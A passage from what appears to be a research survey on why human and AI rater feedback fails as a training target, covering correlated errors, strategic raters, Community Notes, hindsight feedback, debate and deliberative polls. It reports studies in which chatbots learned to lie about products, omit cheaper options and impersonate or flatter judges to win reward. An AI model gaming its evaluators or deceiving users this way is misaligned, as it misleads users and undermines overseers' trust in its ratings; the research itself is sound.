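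If 101 independent raters judge whether an answer is accurate, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a system learns a confident tone that lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, so asking one rater would be more reliable.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue that the assumption that raters err independently conflicts with the assumption that each is right more often than wrong. Raters who read the same misleading answer tend to make the same mistake, so their errors aren't independent across all questions. Their errors may be independent among misleading answers alone, but each rater may be wrong about those more often than right. They therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable.

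Asking more people can still help, even if raters are more often wrong than right on some questions. If raters are 45% accurate on a fifth of questions and 60% accurate on the rest, a single rater is right 57% of the time and the majority of 101 raters is right just over 80% of the time. But training a system on the majority's approval rewards it for making more of its answers misleading.

### Private and shared errors

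Developers often use ratings to pick the best of many answers. Suppose they have 1,000 answers whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each rater's score is the true value plus a standard normal error. If they average the scores of J raters, the variance of the error in the average is 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J, where ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to study systems that search for high scores. As J grows, the errors unique to each rater average out, leaving a variance of ρ from the error the raters share.

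The best of the 1,000 answers has an expected true value of about 3.24. Choosing by average rating gives 3.24/√(1 + error variance).

| Raters | True value of the chosen answer | Its average rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 100, independent errors | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| 100, errors correlated at 0.3 | 2.84 | 3.71 |

Even when their errors are correlated, 100 raters choose a better answer than one. But they are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent raters, and recruiting a million more would add less than 0.01 to the true value of the answer they choose. Similarly, *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

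When ratings are pooled, an answer can no longer win by suiting one rater's quirk, but it can still win by appealing to a weakness that most raters share. Searching over more answers makes this worse. The correlated raters in the table overrate the chosen answer by 0.87 points, but would overrate it by only 0.41 if it were chosen from ten answers. The example assumes normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality. If the shared error has a heavy tail, strict selection can do much more damage, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, and adding raters won't prevent it.

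People can also trust a large panel too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The evaluators look accurate because they agree closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every rater gives confident answers an undeserved extra point, the scores are the same as if those answers were one point better. Developers need outside evidence, such as whether code runs, to tell the difference.

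AI judges, which developers often use in place of people, seem to share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges with the same ability would have been. On one set of questions, the models were right only 91% of the time when all nine agreed. Kohli reports that people were worth more, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which suggests that their mistakes overlap less. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make could not be counted as a mistake.

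Averaging several reward models has similar limits. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging reduced but did not end the exploitation of reward models' errors, because the models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough reward models, the result depends only on the bias they share.

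Large groups of people share preferences too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. Bold text was one of the two features most consistently associated with votes, after controlling for the other features. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because bold text may make an answer easier to use. However, *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the website, attributes many known rating biases to general human tendencies and says they are hard to remove when collecting votes.

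Companies can select for such leanings without training on votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the one that scored best (summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

### Diverse panels

Raters whose errors have correlation ρ are never more informative than 1/ρ independent raters, however many there are, so reducing the correlation can help more than adding people. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.05 are about as informative as seven independent raters, while a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3 are about as informative as three. This is a reason to recruit people with different backgrounds, knowledge and interests, and to ask them separately, although discussion can sometimes improve their judgement enough to make up for the lost independence.

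Raters may lose their independence in a less obvious way if they defer to the same few AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that this deference may make people's errors correlated. If an annotator in Brazil and another in Poland both ask the same chatbot which answer is better, the second rating adds little information to the first.

A diverse panel can cancel out only the errors that its members don't share. Susceptibility to flattery may partly vary between groups, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found less of it among annotators from five countries than among visitors to Chatbot Arena. But some of it could be common to people in every country, and a more diverse panel would not cancel that part.

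### What an average hides

Suppose 95 of a system's 100 users rate it 0.90, and the other five, whom it harms, rate it 0.10. Its average rating is 0.86, higher than that of a rival system that everyone rates 0.85. Surveying more users would measure the average more precisely but would not reveal the harm. The simulated therapist that learned to target 2% of its users exploited this weakness of averages.

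A larger sample leaves out any group that the developers never ask. A bank that surveys 10,000 loan officers instead of 100 still learns nothing about what applicants think.

Publishing a separate score for each group would expose the 0.10 if the developers knew which users to group together. They may record age and country, but the users at risk are those who are lonely or gullible. Scores from small groups are also noisy, and one dishonest member can change them substantially.

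Developers could go further and choose the system whose worst-served group scores it highest, which in the example is the rival. This rule protects minorities better than an average does, but it gives each group a reason to exaggerate its complaints.

### Raters who want a particular result

People who know that their ratings matter may misreport them. A campaigner might mark down accurate answers that help an opponent. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any ordinary voting rule where three or more options can win and no single voter always decides, there are situations in which someone does better by voting dishonestly. The theorem doesn't establish how often these situations arise, or whether voters would recognise them.

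*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI training. In one example, two raters influence a choice between two answers. A balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each of them, and a one-sided answer is worth 0.75 to rater A and nothing to rater B. Honest ratings favour the balanced answer by 1 to 0.75. If A pretends that the balanced answer is worthless, that answer's total falls to 0.5 and the one-sided answer wins, leaving A 0.25 better off and B 0.5 worse off.

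Even with more raters, one dishonest person can still make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A *strategyproof* method, under which nobody ever gains from misreporting, would prevent this. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, which is 1% for 100 raters. This follows from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's work, which shows that a strategyproof method must either obey one fixed rater, who may disagree with everyone else, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be useless. A developer would probably rather tolerate some dishonesty than risk losing so much of the benefit.

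Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. They estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, take the median weight for every feature, and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last rater claims 500 instead, the median stays at 3 but the average rises to 102.

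The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater compares more answers, but this result rests on demanding assumptions. Raters' values must add up across known features, the system must be able to adjust each feature separately, and the raters must represent the population. Adding raters also increases the data needed from each one. If the number of raters doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error bound from growing. A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If a feature mildly pleases 60 people and seriously harms 40, its median weight is positive.

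Scoring answers by the worst-served group can also be manipulated, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show. Suppose a short answer is worth 6 to group A and 4 to group B, while a long answer is worth 5 to A and 8 to B. The long answer wins because its lowest score is 5, while the short answer's is 4. If A claims that the long answer is worth only 3, the short one wins, so A gains 1 point and B loses 4.

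A large number of honest users does not always outweigh a dishonest one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user's feedback can alter a model for everyone.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to count approval only when it comes from people who normally disagree. Suppose 70 raters lean left and 30 lean right. One statement pleases all 70 on the left and nobody on the right, while another pleases 60% of each side. The partisan statement wins a simple vote by 70 to 60. If the two sides are given equal weight, the other statement wins by 60% to 50%.

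The social network X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write for misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm models each rating as the sum of four parts: the overall average, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It estimates all of these from the ratings. The last part accounts for most of the praise that comes from only one side, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people with different viewpoints like it. X publishes a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is close enough to neutral, and it passes further checks.

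The notes that X publishes seem to be good. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and in which notes reduced the sharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. One cause is that the algorithm, to guard against small groups of supporters, in effect starts every note with about nine unhelpful ratings, so a note with nine real ratings needs them to be twice as good as the threshold.

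Laprevotte tested an alternative rule that keeps separate tallies of support and opposition for the two sides. The rule publishes a note if the note's ratings are at least as strong, on every tally, as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to the records of 857,256 notes, it would have published about three-quarters of the notes X published, typically 0.9 hours earlier, plus 35,945 others. A sample of raters found these extra notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm had published. The test used past ratings, so it can't show how people would behave once they knew the new rule.

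Manipulation could be a serious problem for X's algorithm. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm's public code on 20,000 simulated notes. It failed completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating. The algorithm normally excludes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but this minority was large enough to shift it. Even with honest raters, the algorithm withheld over 40% of helpful notes in every realistic condition tested. It made fewer errors when people rated notes from the opposing side. These results depend on how the researchers simulated people, and the high accuracy of real vaccine notes suggests that such failures don't always occur.

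Requiring agreement between sides protects a minority only if the algorithm treats that minority as one of the sides. Meta uses X's algorithm for a similar programme in the United States, and asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, about expanding the programme abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warns that X's algorithm is designed for a single division, while a country may be divided by religion, language, ethnicity and caste at once. The algorithm finds whichever division best explains the ratings, and an expert told the Board that this could be people's opinions of a soccer star. Two large groups that disagree about the star might then agree on a harmful note about a small minority. The Board also worries that people who speak a less common language or lack reliable internet access may hardly take part. In *Community Notes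 PAO* (2026), Meta agrees to consider the Board's criteria but commits to implementing the recommendation only in part.

Rules of this kind could also limit flattery by AI systems. In the effort example, suppose half of users ignore impression (b = 0) and half are easily impressed (b = 4). A system that maximises their average rating acts as if everyone had b = 2, and each user gets a true value of 4.47. If developers instead use the rating from the less satisfied half, which is always the half that ignores impression, the system puts all its effort into quality and each user gets 6.32. However, if both halves have b = 4, each user gets 2.83 under either rule.

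The choice of groups is therefore crucial. People on the left and right disagree about politics, but both may enjoy being told that they are right, and X's formula would count charm as helpfulness if it appealed equally to both sides. Requiring agreement between a chatbot's user and the other people its advice affects might work better, because telling one person in a dispute that they are right is unlikely to please the other. But the other person would have to see the advice, which may come from a private conversation.

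## Trials of later and better-informed feedback

Asking more people does little to correct mistakes that most of them make. Many of these mistakes happen because people rate an answer before they know how things turned out, or without any way to check it. Developers could instead ask later, ask again, or give raters some help. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on questions with a known right answer.

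### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat has not yet used the product, so the rating is partly a forecast, which the chatbot has just influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. Its *foresight value* is the benefit the user expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends. Its *hindsight value* is the expected benefit when the outcomes come from a model of the world without access to the conversation. Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing such outcomes, real or simulated.

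Advice affects both values, because it affects what the user buys. But once the user has bought something, nothing the chatbot said can change how good the purchase is, so raising false hopes increases the foresight value without increasing the hindsight value.

In Liang and colleagues' main example, a customer needs a television with an 8K screen, a very high resolution. The chatbot can see the features of the three sets on sale, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility follows a simple rule:

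- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a set that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable set scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid.

If the suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. Now suppose none of the three has an 8K screen.

| What the chatbot says | What the customer does | Utility the customer expects | Utility the customer gets |
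|---|---|---|---|
| None of them is 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one is 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Feedback at the end of the chat favours the lie by 1 point, while feedback after delivery favours the truth by 1 point.

Training on real purchases would be slow and would leave people with bad televisions, so Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the outcomes. The simulator's errors can still give the chatbot a reason to lie. Liang and colleagues argue otherwise because the chatbot's words can't affect those errors, but the chatbot can steer customers towards purchases that the simulator already overrates. If the simulator wrongly scored an unsuitable set as a perfect purchase 60% of the time, lying to sell it would earn 0.2 points on average, while honesty would earn nothing.

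### The shopping trial

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise simulated customers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, chose what to buy and said which of two shops had given better service. In one version of the training it compared the shops straight after the conversations, and in the other it did so only after being told how the purchases had turned out.

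The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the television shop and others like it, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When models were trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made average utility positive, even when the simulator was a much weaker model. Both results also appeared when the models recommended restaurants and online courses.

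Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

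| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was far more likely to mislead them. This is unusually clear evidence that people's ratings can fail to reflect how well they were served, because the utility rule leaves little doubt about which customers were better served.

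The study is weaker evidence about training on real people's hindsight, because simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios tested, but that is a small sample. The outcome also came within a five-minute study, and participants were shopping to someone else's specification, so the chatbot had no chance to change what they wanted.

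Hindsight training had some effect outside the shop. Llama-3-8B's average score on tests of factual reliability rose from 0.44 to 0.50. But a measure of how far its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, which is closer to flattery, improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Losses that nobody regrets

One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows a fault that hindsight feedback did not reveal. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two suitable models, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what they had asked for, at a utility of 0.81. They had no reason to complain because they never found out about the cheaper machine.

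Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which customers received full information afterwards, which would expose this kind of omission. Real customers rarely get full information. For example, someone who accepts a job on a chatbot's advice will learn what that job is like, but not what the other job would have been like.

Hindsight feedback also requires the rater to recognise a bad outcome. In the Claude conversations, ratings fell when users regretted acting on advice but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Simulation could help if the developers showed the simulated consequences to someone the chatbot had never influenced. But that would remove the affected person from the process, and the outsider might not know what that person had wanted.

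### Fresh feedback in rounds

Developers can also collect new feedback as the model changes. In simulations, Wolf and colleagues measured the gain from each of four rounds of feedback, using new comparisons on 1,000 requests per round.

In the first round, the simulated raters' score for the answers rose, then collapsed below zero as training moved the model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance from the start. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

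The best results came from keeping every earlier comparison and restarting from the original model each round. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit its reward was hard to repair. In one such set-up, the model exploited the reward again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward models had fresh data. Developers who discover a fault may therefore have to collect better feedback and also discard the faulty model, losing whatever else it had learned.

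Fresh comparisons help the reward model match the raters' judgments, but they don't correct judgments that go against the raters' own interests. Repeated rounds of optimisation can also make a small bias grow. In the earlier example, one round of weak optimisation raised agreement with a false belief from 20% to 23%. If the raters never change and each of four rounds starts from the last version of the model, agreement reaches about 36%. If each round restarts from the original model, it stays at 23%.

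The theorem about updating a proxy during optimisation gave a more favourable result because its evaluator saw the whole state of the world, not just another batch of answers.

### Two advisers instead of one

Raters may judge an answer better if someone argues against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that lying would be harder when an equally capable opponent was looking for the lie.

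The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has this structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both arrangements with questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers could read the stories, but the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and a program marked which of the advisers' quotations appeared in the text.

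| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also increased the optimisation pressure by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. When two advisers argued against each other, this made the AI judge more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the adviser with the right answer more. When there was only one adviser, and no one to object, it made the judge less accurate.

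The result depended on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, the dishonest side could have invented a different story. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read something the judge had not. Later studies in which debaters lacked that advantage have found smaller and less consistent benefits from debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not clearly change among those who dealt with one adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

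Debate therefore helped people who had started out misinformed, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% they would have got by guessing. Judges of debates who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were more reliable, with 75% of them right, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did, and some became less accurate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Developers who replace human raters with weaker models cannot assume that debate will help those models as it helps people.

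### Training against a critic

These judges all assessed arguments by models that had not been trained to persuade them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to persuade its judge. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the fraction of favourable verdicts, so six favourable verdicts gave a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the fraction of unfavourable verdicts, 0.25 in this example. The same model played solver and critic, and learned from both roles.

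Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, and before training was two-thirds complete, nearly every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

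The critic gamed the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, and they think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic produced fake quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

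In another test, the judge compared two solutions without a critic. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one solution.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and the critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This doesn't contradict the value of a reply in Kenton and colleagues' training, because Elasky and colleagues did not train the critic, so it had not learned to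 bluff.

A contest of persuasion is hard to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models cooperate instead, reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This could suit ordinary users better, provided the models disagree about the things that matter and do not settle on the same mistake.

### Evidence without a verdict

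Raters could also have a research assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

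The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Only one clearly worked, which was showing them the AI's search results and selected passages without its reasoning or conclusion. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing them two opposing sets of arguments did not help either. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with several raters per sentence, each shown only the evidence.

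The benefit was gone later, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then made no difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. People can become better judges with experience, as the argument for adaptive evaluators requires, but assistance that helps beginners can make more skilled raters less accurate.

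Nobody in this study trained Gemini to fool the assisted raters. A system trained that way might learn to make claims that search results misleadingly support, so the 91.3% applies more to ordinary errors than to gaming.

### Matching the remedies to the failures

The table sets these remedies against the four ways a rater's judgement can fail.

| Remedy | Enjoys flattery | Wrong about the facts | Wants have changed | Cannot judge the outcome |
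|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Helps if the flattery leads to a visible loss | Helps if the outcome reveals the error | Does not help | Helps if the outcome arrives in time |
| Fresh rounds of ratings | Helps only if raters tire of it | Helps only if raters have learned more | May reward the change | Does not help |
| Debate or a critic | Largely untested | Helps if the judge can check the claims | Largely untested | Helps with technical difficulty, not with delay |
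| Evidence for raters | Unlikely to help | Helps, at least until raters improve | Does not help | Helps with technical difficulty, not with delay |

The remedies work best on factual error, which most of the trials were designed to measure. A buyer can check whether a television has an 8K screen, but someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother has no specification to consult. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find sycophantic arguments much harder to detect when a question has no objective answer.

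A critic might still help there by presenting the brother's side. But people in the dispute experiments liked a critical adviser less than an agreeable one, so a developer would have to reward the system for how well the user's judgement stood up to the criticism rather than for how pleasant the conversation was. None of these trials tested that approach.

Changes in what people want are an even harder problem for hindsight feedback. Bob, who came to love conspiracy theories, would give feedback that was sincere, well informed about the consequences and entirely favourable.

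### Outcomes that arrive too late

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches a perfect judgement as the rater sees further ahead. The proof assumes that people *discount* the future, so that each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the rater sees outcomes up to N periods ahead, later outcomes can make up at most a share γ^(N+1) of the total that could be at stake.

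With monthly periods, a year of hindsight leaves up to 25% of the total unseen if γ = 0.9, and up to 88% if γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore reassuring for buying a television, but much less so for choosing a career or a child's education, where people care about outcomes decades away.

Most feedback is collected much less than a year after the interaction. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises the usual practice of collecting judgements during the interaction and argues for methods that track how users' evaluations change. Some researchers are starting to use real outcomes instead of ratings. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests AI agents on replayed records of real events and, at the end of each simulated day, can remind them what they had committed to and what then happened. Replaying history avoids the wait, and the agents cannot use persuasion to change the recorded outcomes. But the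 tests cover only weeks, and the records cannot show what would have happened if people had followed the agent's advice.

Simulation can look further ahead than any survey, but its long-range forecasts are the hardest to check. If a simulator predicts that a style of tutoring will leave pupils better at mathematics in ten years, developers can train on that prediction now but must wait ten years to find out whether it was right. Until then the forecast is itself a proxy, and a tutoring system trained on it could find the kinds of teaching that the simulator overrates. A debate between two models could expose a weak forecast, but the judge would have only today's evidence.

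Pupils could report back as adults, when they know which skills they needed. By then the developers would have replaced the tutor many times, and the pupils wouldn't know how they would have turned out without it.

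## Trials of deliberation among affected people

Most of the raters described so far judged quickly and alone. Developers could instead show a group of affected people the evidence about a system, let them question experts and argue about it, and only then ask what they think. Their judgement should be harder to game than a quick rating, because the system can't flatter people in a discussion it takes no part in, and a member who spots a trick can point it out to the others. But most trials of deliberation have tested whether it changes opinions, produces agreement and satisfies participants. They don't show how well a group's judgement would resist a system trained to win its approval.

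### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

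1. A polling organisation drew a random sample designed to resemble the electorate and asked for people's opinions on 47 policy proposals.
2. Participants received a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it.
3. They discussed the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions.
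4. Each group agreed on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagreed with one another.
5. Participants answered the original questions again, in confidence.

A control group of 844 people answered the questions at about the same times without attending. Participants never had to reach a joint decision or vote by a show of hands, so they had little reason to go along with the majority. Citizens' assemblies are similar but usually meet over several weekends and agree on recommendations.

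### What a weekend of discussion changed

Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had moved significantly closer on 20 of these by the end of the weekend. The control group hardly changed. The table gives the gap between the parties' average support for five proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

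| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.07 | 3.26 |

Some changes were very large. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The increases in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance.

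Participants also learned more about the issues, but information alone probably doesn't explain the changes in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions. This suggests developers can't get the same effect by attaching a fact sheet to a rating form.

These results show that considered opinions differ from quick ones, but they can't show that considered opinions are more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer to how many refugees a country should admit.

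The new opinions also faded. The 2024 follow-up used a left–right scale from 0 to 10. Participants had moved 1.17 points to the left on immigration over the weekend, but only 0.34 points of that shift remained ten months later. Compared with the control group, they seem to have kept no lasting change in their policy views. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, since forgetting the arguments doesn't make someone a better judge. But a developer who trained a model on the panel's conclusions for a year would be relying on opinions that many members no longer held.

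### When discussion drives people apart

Discussion can also make opinions more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. He argues that it happens because a group that already leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and because its members compare themselves with one another and adjust their views to fit in.

Deliberative polls try to remove both causes with balanced briefings, mixed groups and confidential answers, and America in One Room suggests that this can work. Less careful designs may fail. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) notes that research on citizens' assemblies has found both unifying and polarising effects, and both better and worse decisions.

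The danger is greatest if a company consults only its most enthusiastic customers. A panel drawn from the campaign to keep GPT-4o would have heard many arguments for the model and few against it. After a weekend of deliberation, its members might be more certain but no better informed.

### An AI mediator trained for approval

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predicted rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

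The researchers used people's rankings and ratings of earlier statements to train the system to maximise the group's approval. This is much like RLHF, and the results show what happens when people's approval of a summary becomes the target.

In 75 groups, one person acted as a rival mediator, with some training and a bonus promised for winning. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

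Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within groups as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score also rose by about eight points after mediation, but didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

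The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts. But these participants heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a well-written final statement may still contain a mistake the group shared from the start.

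Larger groups could make approval a worse target. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that optimising for endorsement among very many people might produce short, bland statements that give nobody a reason to object. The result would also be hard to verify, because few people would read 1,000 opinions to check whether the AI had invented some of them. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect every step. This method has not yet been tested.

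### Measuring whether people reasoned together

A group can approve of a statement because its members understood one another or because the wording was agreeable. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that measures of politeness and engagement can't tell these cases apart either, and recommends the Deliberative Reason Index.

Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "cost matters more than speed", and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average difference between these two correlations. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings correlate at only 0.2, they score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If both correlations are 0.2, they score 1 even though they disagree about a great deal, because they disagree about policy to the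 same extent as they disagree about what is important.

Researchers have validated the index on 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events, where it rose when deliberation succeeded. It too could be gamed if it became a target, because a facilitator who talked everyone into identical ratings and rankings would get a perfect score.

### Public input into a model's rules

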